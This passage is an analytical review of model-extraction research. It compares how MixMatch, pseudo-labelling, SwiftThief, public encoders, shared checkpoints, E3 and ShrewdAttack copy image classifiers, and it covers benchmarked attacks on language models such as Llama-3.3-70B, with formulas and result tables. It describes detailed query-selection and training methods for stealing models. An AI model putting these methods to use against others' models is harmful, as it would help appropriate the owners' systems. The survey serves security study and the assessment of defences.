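Sharpening moves probability towards the most likely class. If $p_k$ is the average probability for class *k*, the guessed label is

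$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where *T* is a temperature below 1. At $T=0.5$ this squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59.

MixMatch limits overfitting because the substitute must fit the queried images while also giving consistent predictions for different versions of thousands of other images and for blends of them.

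The comparison with Zhao and colleagues showed large gains on CIFAR-10. On house numbers, *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* reports that MixMatch raised fidelity from 79.5% to 96.4% with 250 queries and from 89.9% to 97.5% with 1,000. If ordinary training fitted all 250 answers, the gap between its fidelity on the queries and on test images was about 21 points, while MixMatch's was at most 4. Genç's pretraining hardly helped on the same dataset. Genç's best substitute was 90.3% accurate with 4,000 queries, while ordinary training in the 2019 experiments reached 89.5% with 1,000. The targets, networks and query images differed, but pretraining with SimCLR was clearly not the best use of unlabelled house numbers.

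Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, rated MixMatch the best of six kinds of attack when queries are few. They attributed this mainly to its access to many images from the target's own task, which many attackers don't have. MixMatch can also make the substitute less useful for crafting adversarial examples. When Liang and colleagues used it against commercial services, it lowered the substitute's agreement with the target on such examples. This may be because smoothing the substitute's predictions moves its decision boundaries away from irregularities in the target's.

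*MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combines MixMatch with entropy-based sampling. It also uses membership inference, which guesses whether the target saw a given image during training, based on the tendency of models to be more confident about their training images. One filter removes images that the target probably didn't train on from the pool, and another gives such images less weight if the attacker has already queried them. After the last query, MixMatch trains the substitute on the queried images and on unqueried ones that the target probably trained on.

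The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 96.1% accuracy. The pool combined its 50,000 training images with 100,000 images from ImageNet. Each attack used 16,000 queries, and the table shows fidelity averaged over five runs.

| Selection rule | Basic attack | With both filters | With filters and MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 84.7% | 89.1% | 92.4% |
| k-centre | 86.3% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| DeepFool | 82.9% | 90.1% | 94.1% |

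MixMatch added 3 to 4 points whichever rule chose the queries, so it can provide something that a selection rule doesn't. Xiao and colleagues used it only to improve accuracy and expected it to pull the substitute away from the target's answers, but fidelity rose too, probably because the target was right so often. When queries were chosen by entropy, MixMatch raised the substitute's accuracy from 88.7% to 91.8%, which alone raises the lowest possible fidelity from 84.8% to 87.9%. The result might have been different with a less accurate target.

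The budget of 16,000 queries is large, and the pool was unusually favourable. MixMatch added less than 2 points with DeepFool and a pool that contained none of the target's training images.

### Pseudo-labels for confident images

Genç's pseudo-labelling method is simpler than MixMatch. After fine-tuning on the target's answers, the substitute classifies the unqueried images. If it gives an image's top class a probability above 0.98, the image gets that class as its label. Every other image gets the label of the most similar labelled image, measured by the cosine similarity of their feature vectors. The final substitute trains on all the images.

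The accuracy of these labels shows why querying uncertain images and pseudo-labelling confident ones fit together. With 4,000 answers, 44,328 of 54,000 images passed the threshold, and 98.34% of their labels were correct. When Genç dropped the threshold and used the substitute's top class for every image, 92.82% were correct. The accuracy on the 9,672 images below the threshold must therefore have been

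$$\frac{54{,}000 \times 0.9282 - 44{,}328 \times 0.9834}{9{,}672} \approx 0.675.$$

The substitute misclassified about one in three uncertain images but fewer than one in fifty confident ones. Sending an uncertain image to the target would therefore correct a mistake about twenty times as often as sending a confident one. These error rates are based on the true classes, not the target's answers, but the target had trained on most of the images and probably classifies nearly all of those correctly.

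Pseudo-labels could also fix the bias that entropy-based sampling introduces into the training set, because they add the clear images that the queries leave out. The substitute learns little new from these images, since a prediction of 0.98 already has a loss of only $-\ln 0.98 \approx 0.02$. But they make it less likely to change its correct answers while it adapts to the difficult images.

Neither method finds the substitute's confident mistakes. About 740 of the 44,328 confident labels were wrong, and training on those makes the substitute more certain of its errors. For example, if the substitute confidently labels a picture of a husky in snow as a husky, it will train on that label even if the target labels the picture as a wolf.

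In Genç's experiments, pseudo-labels added about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 3 to 6 points on house numbers, where they turned the deficit at 2,000 queries into a lead. The threshold hardly mattered on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 queries, where using confident labels alone gave accuracies between 91.1% and 91.5% for every threshold from 0 to 0.98, compared with 91.0% without pseudo-labels. Lower thresholds let in more wrong labels but also more varied images, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out. It is unclear how much the similarity step improved the uncertain labels. When applied to all 50,000 unqueried images, it was right 89% of the time, which is worse than the substitute's own predictions.

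Genç also copied a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 600 queries and an encoder that SimCLR had pretrained on ImageNet. Pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 85.7% to 88.8%, a difference of 19 images in a test set of 624. But the queries were exactly 300 pneumonia cases and 300 normal ones, and an attacker with unlabelled X-rays couldn't have picked such a balanced set without already knowing the diagnoses.

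Genç concludes that the full method outperforms MixMatch at every query budget tested for both. In this comparison, both attacks drew their queries from the target's CIFAR-10 training images.

| Queries | MixMatch: accuracy | MixMatch: points below its target | Genç: accuracy | Genç: points below the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 88.0% | 7.8 | 87.7% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 90.6% | 5.1 | 90.4% | 4.0 |
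| 4,000 | 93.3% | 2.5 | 92.5% | 1.9 |

MixMatch produced the more accurate substitute each time. Genç's claim is based on the gap in accuracy between substitute and target, and most of Genç's apparent advantage comes from having a weaker target, which was 94.4% accurate on test images, compared with 95.75% for MixMatch's. Both attackers received almost the same labels, because a target classifies nearly all of its own training images correctly, so the better target gave MixMatch little help. The two methods did about equally well, though MixMatch used a network with only 1.5 million parameters and no separate pretraining stage.

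## Where the features come from: matched data, unrelated data and public models

Genç's encoder and MixMatch both used CIFAR-10 images to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. Few attackers have proxy data that match the target's task this closely, so the practical value of pretraining depends on how well it works with less closely matched images.

The largest gain that Zhao and colleagues reported, 41 points on STL-10, came from a mild test of this. The dataset includes 100,000 unlabelled images for pretraining, which git-disl's *The STL-10 dataset* describes as coming from "a similar but broader distribution" than the labelled ones. They aren't limited to the ten labelled classes, which are all animals and vehicles. All the images came from ImageNet, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. An attacker who pretrains on the unlabelled images therefore has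 photographs from the same source as the target's training data, and many probably show the target's classes. Copying a model would be much harder with unrelated images, such as holiday photographs for a road-sign recogniser.

The query budget on STL-10 was also generous. The dataset has 5,000 labelled training images, 500 per class. If the target trained on those, 4,000 queries gave the attacker 80% as many labels as the target's owner had.

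### SwiftThief: features shaped by the target's answers

Lee and colleagues designed SwiftThief for attackers who have no images from the target's task. Zhao and colleagues finish contrastive learning before the first query, but SwiftThief repeats it after every batch of queries and applies it to the target's outputs as well as to unlabelled images. The encoder can then learn distinctions that only the target makes.

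The attack divides its budget into ten equal batches and repeats four steps:

1. Send a batch to the target. The first batch is random.
2. Train the encoder with a contrastive loss on both queried and unqueried images.
3. Starting from that encoder, train the encoder and head together to reproduce the target's soft labels.
4. Use the resulting substitute to choose the next batch.

The contrastive loss in step 2 has three terms,

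$$L = L_{\text{self}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{soft}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reg}}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1,\quad \lambda_2 = 0.01.$$

$L_{\text{self}}$ is SimSiam's loss on unqueried images, which makes the features of two views of the same image similar. $L_{\text{soft}}$ extends this to different images. It makes the features of two queried images similar if the target gave them similar answers. For views *i* and *j* with soft labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, the strength of the pull is

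$$\eta_{ij} = \left(1-\frac{H(y_i)}{\ln K}\right)\left(1-\frac{H(y_j)}{\ln K}\right)\cos(y_i, y_j),$$

where *H* is entropy, *K* is the number of classes and the last factor is the cosine of the angle between the two soft labels.

Suppose there are three classes and the target gives two images the same soft label, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Each bracket is then 0.90 and the cosine is 1, so the pull is 0.81. If the second label were (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the cosine would be 0.02 and the pull would almost vanish. The pull also almost vanishes if both labels are (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), because labels this close to uniform give little reason to group the images.

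The paper prints plus signs in the two brackets. This must be a mistake, because the text describes each bracket as 0 for an evenly spread answer and 1 for a certain one. With plus signs, the pull would be 4 for the two uncertain images and 1.21 for the two clear ones, so training would most strongly group the images for which the target's answers were least certain. The sign makes no difference for hard labels, because their entropy is always zero.

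$L_{\text{reg}}$ is meant to reduce overfitting in classes with few answers. It changes a queried image slightly, in the direction that most disturbs its features, and trains the encoder to resist the change. (The printed formula has another slip here, since it picks the change that makes the features most alike.) An image in a class with *N* answers gets the weight

$$c = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{N}},$$

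where $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.999, the weight is 0.10 for a class with 10 answers and 0.0016 for a class with 1,000.

### Switching from uncertain images to rare classes

After the random first batch, SwiftThief queries the images with the highest entropy. Later it may switch to looking for rare classes, which are those with fewer answers than the average class. The attack takes the rarest class and gives each unqueried image *j* the score

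$$s_j = \sum_{i} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_j-h_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where *i* runs over the queried images that the target put in that class, *h* is an image's feature vector and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. It then queries the images with the highest scores. If the encoder places images of one class together, the target will probably put many of these in the rare class too. The attack fills each batch in five parts and works out the rarest class again before each part, so that it doesn't send too many images of one kind.

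These images may be far from any class boundary, so Lee and colleagues delay the switch until

$$B - |Q| \le N_R\,(\mu-\mu_R).$$

The left side is the number of queries remaining. On the right, $N_R$ is the number of rare classes, $\mu$ is the average number of answers per class and $\mu_R$ is the average for the rare classes alone. The attack switches when the remaining queries are just enough to bring the rare classes up to the average. Suppose an attacker has used 24,000 of 30,000 queries on ten classes, so the average class has 2,400 answers. If four rare classes average 900, they need 4 × 1,500 = 6,000 more answers, which is the number of queries left.

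The rule can find more examples of a class only after the target has labelled at least one. If the target has never returned the label "wolf", there are no wolf examples to measure distances from.

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of SwiftThief by adding them one at a time. The table shows accuracy averaged over five targets after 30,000 soft-label queries.

| Attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
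| None of the four parts | 72.2% |
| Add contrastive learning on queried images | 79.6% |
| Add contrastive learning on unqueried images | 85.5% |
| Add the regulariser for rare classes | 86.8% |
| Add rare-class selection | 88.1% |

The first row equals the average of the paper's results for ActiveThief, so it was probably the starting point. Contrastive learning added 13 of the 16 points. More than half of that gain came from contrastive learning on queried images, which an attack can't do if it pretrains before its first query. The unqueried images added 6 points, even though they were ImageNet photographs and most of the targets had little to do with photographs of objects. The gains might differ if the parts were added in another order.

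SwiftThief depends heavily on soft labels. When the target returned hard labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.7% to 67.7%, only a point above MixMatch. On road signs it fell from 94.2% to 77.6%, still 10 points above the best competing attack.

### Testing the pretraining attack on ImageNet photographs

Lee and colleagues also ran six earlier attacks, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, on the same five targets. The attackers had no images from the targets' tasks and chose their queries from 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The targets and substitutes were all ResNet-18 networks. The table shows the substitutes' accuracy after 30,000 soft-label queries. Knockoff Nets is the baseline that uses random queries, and EuroSAT is a set of satellite pictures of types of land use.

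| Target | Knockoff Nets | ActiveThief | MixMatch | Zhao and colleagues | SwiftThief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 74.1% | 82.2% | 61.3% | 54.0% | 95.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 74.6% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 71.7% | 88.3% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 74.8% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 53.8% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 56.1% | 59.9% | 71.3% | 73.7% | 79.7% |
| EuroSAT (land use) | 64.4% | 67.4% | 59.2% | 71.7% | 82.8% |

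Of the seven attacks, the one by Zhao and colleagues had the second-highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT and the lowest on the other three targets. Its accuracy was 18 points higher than that of Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, but 20 points lower on MNIST and 21 points lower on road signs.

The paper doesn't report fidelity, but the accuracies limit its possible range. The road-sign target was 96.7% accurate, so fidelity was between 50% and 57% for the attack by Zhao and colleagues and between 71% and 78% for Knockoff Nets. The ranges don't overlap on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or EuroSAT either, so the two attacks rank the same by fidelity as by accuracy on every target except possibly SVHN.

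The obvious explanation is that pretraining helps when the proxy images resemble the target's. ImageNet contains many photographs of birds, dogs and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, but few handwritten digits. The MixMatch results partly support this. MixMatch also learns from unlabelled images, and it too did much better than Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10 but much worse on MNIST.

Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because the attack gained 7 points on EuroSAT even though ImageNet photographs don't look much like satellite pictures either. The augmentations may matter, since a digit or road sign can lose its meaning when flipped, while a flipped satellite picture of a forest still shows a forest. But in that case the loss on house numbers should also have been large, and it was only 3 points.

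SwiftThief's results also show that ImageNet photographs can be used to copy these targets. It used the same photographs for contrastive learning and as queries, and reached 95.5% on MNIST and 94.2% on road signs. Entropy-based sampling alone does not explain the losses, because ActiveThief also uses it and beat Knockoff Nets on all five targets. The losses seem to come from pretraining without the target's answers, choosing the first batch with an untrained head, or how Lee and colleagues set up the attack.

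The set-up is somewhat suspect. A poor starting point should matter less after 30,000 answers, since fine-tuning can replace most of what the encoder learned in pretraining. A deficit of 20 points at that stage suggests that the encoder was frozen or the training settings were wrong for it. Lee and colleagues don't describe these settings for the competing attacks, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Their test gives good reason to doubt that the attack works with every set of photographs and every target, but it doesn't establish why the attack failed on these three targets.

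### Downloading an encoder

Attackers may not need to pretrain an encoder, because research groups and companies have published many that anyone can download. Knockoff Nets used one in 2019, and today's are much better. Many are vision transformers (ViTs), networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

*Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) studied attacks in which both the target's owner and the attacker start from public encoders. The targets classified CIFAR-10, 67 kinds of indoor scene (Indoor-67) or 256 kinds of object (Caltech-256). Some were ResNets pretrained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet images, and others were ViTs pretrained on a larger version with 14 million. The attacker sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, received hard labels and kept a tenth of them for validation. The main substitute was ViT-L/16, which has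 about 300 million parameters. The attacker froze its encoder and trained only a new head.

The table gives its fidelity to four kinds of target.

| Target's encoder | Part of the target trained for its task | CIFAR-10 | Indoor-67 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Head only | 75.4% | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Head only | 91.1% | 46.8% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Whole network | 93.1% | 49.5% | 61.7% |
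| ViT-B/16 | Whole network | 91.1% | 54.0% | 57.0% |

A fidelity above 90% on CIFAR-10 is very good for 5,000 hard labels on unrelated photographs. Jindal and colleagues needed 30,000 hard labels and five substitutes to reach 84%, although their target was different. Much of the high fidelity comes from the encoder. Raj and Varma plotted its features and found that they separated the CIFAR-10 classes well without any training on CIFAR-10. Public encoders help less on harder tasks. On Indoor-67, the substitutes disagreed with the targets on about half of the images.

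Raj and Varma conclude that targets built on ViTs are easier to copy than those built on ResNets, but this may be mostly because their ViT targets were more accurate. When the owner trained only the head, the ResNet-101 target was 84.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 and the ViT-B/16 target was 94.1%. Their substitutes were 84% and 94% accurate, and models have to agree more often when both are more accurate. When the owner trained the whole network, both targets were about 98% accurate and the substitute agreed slightly more with the ResNet. On Caltech-256, the ResNet-101 target was easier to copy than the ViT-B/16 target whether the owner trained only the head or the whole network.

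A better encoder than the target's can also raise the substitute's accuracy more than its fidelity to the target. One CIFAR-10 target, built on a ResNet-34 with only its head trained, was 82.0% accurate. The substitute was 88.9% accurate but agreed with the target on only 77.9% of test images.

Raj and Varma also varied the attacker's encoder. Against a CIFAR-10 target built on a ResNet-18, fidelity was 64.5% with a ResNet-34 substitute and 77.1% with one built on CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Against a ViT-B/16 target on Indoor-67, replacing ResNet-34 with ViT-L/16 raised fidelity from 25.4% to 46.8%. For small targets on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, however, the ResNet-34 substitute did as well as the ViT substitutes or better.

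All of these encoders were public, including the ResNet-34, so the experiments don't compare a downloaded encoder with one that the attacker pretrains on proxy data. That comparison would show whether private pretraining is still worthwhile. A public encoder probably works better for everyday photographs, because it was trained on more images than most attackers could collect. Private pretraining is more likely to help with unusual images, such as medical scans or photos of factory parts, if the attacker has many unlabelled ones.

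Public encoders don't need to be pretrained on class labels. In another experiment, Raj and Varma gave the target and substitute the same encoder, froze it in both and trained only the heads. With a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet using DINO, a self-supervised method, fidelity was 57.9% on Indoor-67 and 62.2% on Caltech-256. With a ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels on a larger version of ImageNet, it was 51.5% and 61.1%.

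### When the target and substitute share a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved set of a network's parameters. If the target's owner fine-tuned a public checkpoint, an attacker who starts from the same one already has most of the target and has to learn only what fine-tuning changed.

In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. For each task, they trained one target from random weights and fine-tuned another from a pretrained checkpoint, using less data for the second so that both had nearly the same accuracy. Matching the accuracies removes the problem with comparing ViTs and ResNets. The attacker sent 1,000 images from the target's distribution and received the target's scores for every class. The substitute started either from random weights or from the same checkpoint as the pretrained target.

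The table shows fidelity averaged over three runs. The targets were ResNet-18 networks except in the second row, where the target was a Swin Transformer, a kind of ViT. TinyImageNet contains small photographs of objects, and PubFig83 contains celebrity faces.

| Task | Random target, random substitute | Random target, pretrained substitute | Pretrained target, random substitute | Pretrained target, pretrained substitute |
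|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.8% | 75.8% | 66.9% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (Swin) | 44.6% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 65.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 38.1% | 37.9% | 30.5% | 52.9% |
| PubFig83 | 35.8% | 29.9% | 18.3% | 53.3% |

Starting the substitute from the checkpoint raised fidelity by 12 to 35 points when the target had also started from it. When the target had started from random weights, the same checkpoint raised fidelity by 9 points in one case, made little difference in two and lowered it by 6 points on faces. It still made the substitute slightly more accurate on faces (18.6% instead of 17.8%). Good general features can move a substitute towards the right answers and away from the target's answers, at least when the target is often wrong. The two face targets were only about 35% accurate.

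The results also suggest that pretraining protects a target from attackers who don't have the checkpoint. Substitutes that started from random weights agreed less with the pretrained target on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues consider this weak protection because the checkpoint is public. An attacker still has to work out which checkpoint the owner used, but could train a substitute from each likely one and compare them on a few of the target's answers held back from training. This wouldn't require a new batch of queries for each substitute.

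The advantage is greatest when the owner trained only the head. Target and substitute then compute exactly the same features *h*, and the target's probabilities for classes *k* and *K* satisfy

$$\ln\frac{p_k}{p_K} = (\mathbf{w}_k-\mathbf{w}_K)\cdot h + (\beta_k-\beta_K).$$

Tramèr and colleagues solved the same equation for logistic regression in 2016, using raw inputs instead of features. With *d* features, $d+1$ suitable soft labels determine the whole head, however many classes there are. ViT-L/16 has 300 million parameters but only 1,024 features, so in principle 1,025 exact answers would copy it with 100% fidelity, just as they would a linear model with 1,024 inputs.

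This isn't possible with hard labels. Raj and Varma found that when the target and substitute shared a frozen ViT-L/16 encoder, 5,000 hard-label queries produced a fidelity of 94.7% on CIFAR-10 but only 58.5% on Indoor-67 and 61.0% on Caltech-256. Because the encoder was identical, all the disagreement came from the head. A head for 256 classes has about 262,000 parameters, and only 4,500 of the labels were available to train it. Many of the classes probably appeared only a few times in those labels.

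### Public models for choosing queries

Public models can also help an attacker choose the first queries, when the substitute's own uncertainty is still useless.

*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack called E3 that does this with class names. The attacker must know the names of the target's classes and have proxy data sorted into named classes, such as ImageNet. A public text encoder turns each name into a vector. E3 then sums the cosine similarities between each proxy class and all the target's classes, and draws more images from the proxy classes with higher totals. For a target that recognises animals, "tabby cat" would score higher than "teapot".

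On CIFAR-10 with 100,000 soft-label queries, careful selection raised accuracy by only 0.37 points over random ImageNet photographs. The gain may be small because 100,000 random photographs already include plenty of animals and vehicles. Selection might help more with 1,000 queries, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that.

E3's overall results are more informative about unmatched data. Using ImageNet photographs and no pretrained encoder, its substitute reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for the target. With 50,000 images from the target's own distribution, it reached 95.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the substitute reached 72.3% with ImageNet photographs and 78.4% with matched images, compared with 77.3% for the target. An attacker with enough queries can therefore largely make up for unmatched photographs on an easy task, but less so on a harder one.

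Part of E3's success comes from how it uses soft labels. Modern networks often give their top class nearly all the probability, so a soft label can carry little more information than a hard one. E3 therefore flattens the soft labels by applying MixMatch's sharpening formula with a temperature far above 1. At a temperature of 10, (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) becomes about (0.44, 0.29, 0.26), so the substitute also has to learn how the target ranks the less likely classes.

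*ShrewdAttack* (2023) combines a downloaded encoder with two ways of choosing queries. The targets were two image classifiers that the researchers had trained on Microsoft's Azure platform, one for landscapes and city scenes and one for clothes. The substitute was SqueezeNet, a small network pretrained on ImageNet. The proxy data matched the task well because they mixed images from the targets' datasets with pictures found by searching Google for related words.

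An autoencoder first compresses every proxy image to 16 numbers. The attack then groups the compressed images into clusters and selects images at various distances from each cluster's centre. This cut the pool from 16,450 images to 3,786 for the scene classifier, and from 40,626 to 10,759 for clothes. The final substitutes were 2.67 and 4.67 points more accurate, respectively, than when the pool was a random subset of the same size. Autoencoders gave poor features for classification in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, but those features may be good enough to recognise near-duplicates, which often have similar pixels.

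The attack then works through the smaller pool in five rounds. It sends an image to the target only if the substitute gives its top class a probability below 0.9, which kept the number of queries to 1,204 for scenes and 2,150 for clothes. The substitutes' accuracy was about 91% for scenes and 87% for clothes, or 96.1% and 95.2% of the targets' accuracy.

*ShrewdAttack* is probably the published attack closest to the recipe by Zhao and colleagues, but it uses a public encoder instead of private pretraining. Its results show that the combination can work with few queries and well-matched images. They don't show how much the encoder contributed, because every substitute started from it. The attack also discards answers the target was uncertain about. This improved accuracy, but it removes examples near the target's class boundaries, which an attacker interested in fidelity would most want.

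### Language models

Attackers who copy language models usually start from a pretrained model, because pretraining teaches a model to write. Raj and Varma cite a 2019 attack by Krishna and colleagues that copied models fine-tuned from BERT, an early public language model, by sending them text unrelated to their task. Unrelated queries may hurt less here because both models already learned the language in pretraining.

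*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under the same conditions. The target was the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and each substitute started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. The attackers saw only the target's text output, not its probabilities.

Two long answers are almost never identical, so the benchmark measures fidelity by the similarity of their wording and meaning, using a score called BERTScore. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score near 0 means that the answers are about as similar as unrelated sentences. Accuracy is the average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The researchers tried four of the attacks at three budgets:

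| Attack | Accuracy with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries | Fidelity score with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7%, 61.1%, 60.5% | 0.34, 0.34, 0.14 |
| SODA | 60.9%, 61.1%, 61.4% | 0.34, 0.34, 0.16 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7%, 61.1%, 56.3% | 0.34, 0.07, −0.01 |
| QEDKS | 59.9%, 59.1%, 57.7% | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 |

SeqKD trains the substitute directly on the target's responses. SODA then trains it to prefer the target's responses to its own. Model Leeching puts each question into a template and keeps only the final answer, so its substitute stops sounding like the target. QEDKS generates its own prompts, including follow-up questions.

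Using a hundred times as many queries lowered accuracy for three of the four attacks and never raised it by more than 0.6 points. By contrast, substitutes in the image experiments kept improving over the same range. The likely reason is that the 8-billion-parameter model could already do most of what these tests require. The results include no scores for that model before extraction, so it isn't clear whether the attacks improved its scores.

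The fall in fidelity at 10,000 queries looks like a training problem. For SeqKD, the share of four-word sequences that repeated an earlier one in the same response rose from 12% to 46%. A lower learning rate might have prevented this, but the researchers deliberately kept the same training settings at every budget.

None of the six attacks, as tested, chooses prompts by the substitute's uncertainty. QEDKS can schedule its prompts by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, but this feature was off in the benchmark. Four of the others draw prompts from a fixed pool in random order, and Model Leeching applies its templates to prompts from the same pool. The benchmark therefore does not test whether choosing prompts by uncertainty helps to copy a language model that writes text. The nearest evidence is ActiveThief's success with text classifiers.

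Success with classifiers may not carry over to text generation, because entropy is harder to interpret when the output is a whole passage. A substitute asked for a poem about the sea is uncertain about almost every word because many different words would do. When asked for the capital of Australia, it may split its probability between Canberra and Sydney, and one answer from the target would resolve that uncertainty. An attack that added up the entropy over all the words in a response would select the poem request over the question about the capital.

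## How much each part contributes

The attack by Zhao and colleagues pretrains the substitute and also chooses its queries by entropy, so its gains over random sampling could come from either part. To separate them, a researcher would copy the same target four times, with the same query budget and training settings, and measure the fidelity of each copy:

| | Random queries | High-entropy queries |
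|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | *A* | *B* |
| Pretrained encoder | *C* | *D* |

The total gain then splits into three amounts:

$$D-A = (C-A) + (B-A) + (D-C-B+A).$$

The total gain in fidelity splits into what pretraining adds by itself, what entropy querying adds by itself, and an interaction, which is positive if the two together add more than the sum of their separate gains. For example, if fidelity is 35% with neither, 38% with entropy querying alone, 65% with pretraining alone and 72% with both, then pretraining adds 30 points, entropy querying adds 3 and the interaction adds 4. Entropy querying therefore adds 7 points when the substitute is pretrained.

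Pretraining could increase or reduce the benefit of querying high-entropy examples. It should make the substitute's uncertainty a better guide to what to query, but it also leaves less for good queries to improve.

Zhao and colleagues measured *D* for four kinds of pretraining. They also seem to have measured *A*. They don't say how the random-sampling substitute starts, but they list random sampling as an alternative to the four self-supervised methods, so it presumably starts from random weights. They never tested a pretrained encoder with random queries (*C*). Their closest test of *B* is a comparison with ActiveThief's uncertainty rule, which they show only in graphs. On the NSFW filter, the best of the five rival attacks queried random images, so uncertainty without self-supervised pretraining apparently gave no advantage there.

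The autoencoders can roughly stand in for *B*. If their features are about as useful for classification as random weights, any gain over random sampling comes from entropy. Averaged across both local targets and three budgets, the plain autoencoder beat random sampling by 2.5 points, the denoising autoencoder by 3.6, and MoCo by 36. Under that assumption, entropy alone adds a few points, and contrastive pretraining accounts for the rest of MoCo's gain, including any improvement it makes to the queries.

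This estimate is fragile, because autoencoder features are sometimes useful. On the NSFW filter with 1,080 queries, fidelity was 50.3% for random sampling, 58.8% for MoCo, 84.5% for the denoising autoencoder and 91.5% for SimCLR. The last three used the same entropy rule, so the 33-point gap between MoCo and SimCLR comes from the kind of pretraining alone.

Even the four-way experiment would not separate the two effects of a pretrained encoder, which provides the substitute's starting parameters and influences which images look uncertain. A researcher could separate them by using a pretrained substitute to choose the queries and then training a new substitute from random weights on the same answers. If the new substitute did no better than it would with random queries, the encoder's benefit would come entirely from the starting parameters.

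### Evidence from active learning

Active learning researchers have already tested pretraining together with example selection, using human labels. In *On the Marginal Benefit of Active Learning*, Chan, Li and Oymak (2020) combined SimCLR pretraining, rules for choosing which images to label, and further training on unlabelled images, and tested the components separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Pretraining helped most when labels were few. Once the model made good use of the unlabelled images, choosing which ones to label did not help further.

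*Reducing Label Effort* (Bengar et al., 2021) found that self-supervised pretraining saved far more labels than active learning did. Adding active learning to pretraining helped only when labels were plentiful. The advantage of pretraining shrank as the number of labels grew, and had almost disappeared once half the dataset was labelled.

*Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) argues that a learner with few labels should ask about typical examples first and unusual ones only later. Its method groups images by their self-supervised features and labels the most typical image in each group. With ten CIFAR-10 labels chosen this way, a semi-supervised classifier reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 points more than with ten random labels.

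Simple arithmetic shows why selection can matter so much with ten labels. If ten classes are equally common, the expected number that *n* random queries miss completely is

$$10 \times 0.9^{\,n}.$$

Ten random queries miss about 3.5 of the ten classes on average, and the classifier can't learn the label of a class missing from its queries. One query from each group would cover all ten classes if the groups match the classes. With 100 random queries, the expected number of missed classes falls to 0.0003, so querying every group no longer has this advantage. Entropy-based sampling favours the unusual images that Hacohen and colleagues advise leaving until later.

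The unlabelled images in these experiments came from the same datasets as the test images, so the results apply best to attackers with well-matched proxy data. The experiments also measured accuracy rather than agreement with a target model, because the labels came from humans.

### Pretraining and selection on CIFAR-10

Among extraction studies, *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) comes closest to the four-way experiment. Its targets were CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned hard labels. One substitute, SimpleNet, started from random weights, and another, a ResNet-18, had been pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The attacker's images came from CIFAR-10 itself or from CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same ten classes.

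The table shows fidelity to a ResNet-34 target that its owner had trained from random weights.

| Proxy data | Queries | No pretraining, random queries | Pretrained, random queries | Pretrained, optimised queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 51.01% | 82.50% | 84.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 73.64% | 88.54% | 89.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 81.05% | 91.01% | 91.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 86.55% | 92.40% | 92.89% |
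| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 41.62% | 71.49% | 71.99% |
| CINIC-10 | 5,000 | 63.87% | 82.24% | 83.03% |
| CINIC-10 | 10,000 | 71.91% | 84.69% | 85.95% |
| CINIC-10 | 20,000 | 79.94% | 87.52% | 88.69% |

The pretrained substitute led by about 30 points with 1,000 queries and by 6 to 8 with 20,000. Optimising the queries never added as much as 2 points. Even that may overstate the gain, because the last column appears to show the best of three methods at each budget. None of the three used entropy. One was ActiveThief's combination of DeepFool and k-centre, and the other two also sent adversarial examples made from some of the images.

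The two substitutes differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so pretraining may not account for all of the 30 points. But with 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries they were only 2 points apart, so SimpleNet can clearly learn the task when it has enough answers. The ResNet-18's pretraining also used ImageNet's labels, which an attacker who pretrains on unlabelled images doesn't have.

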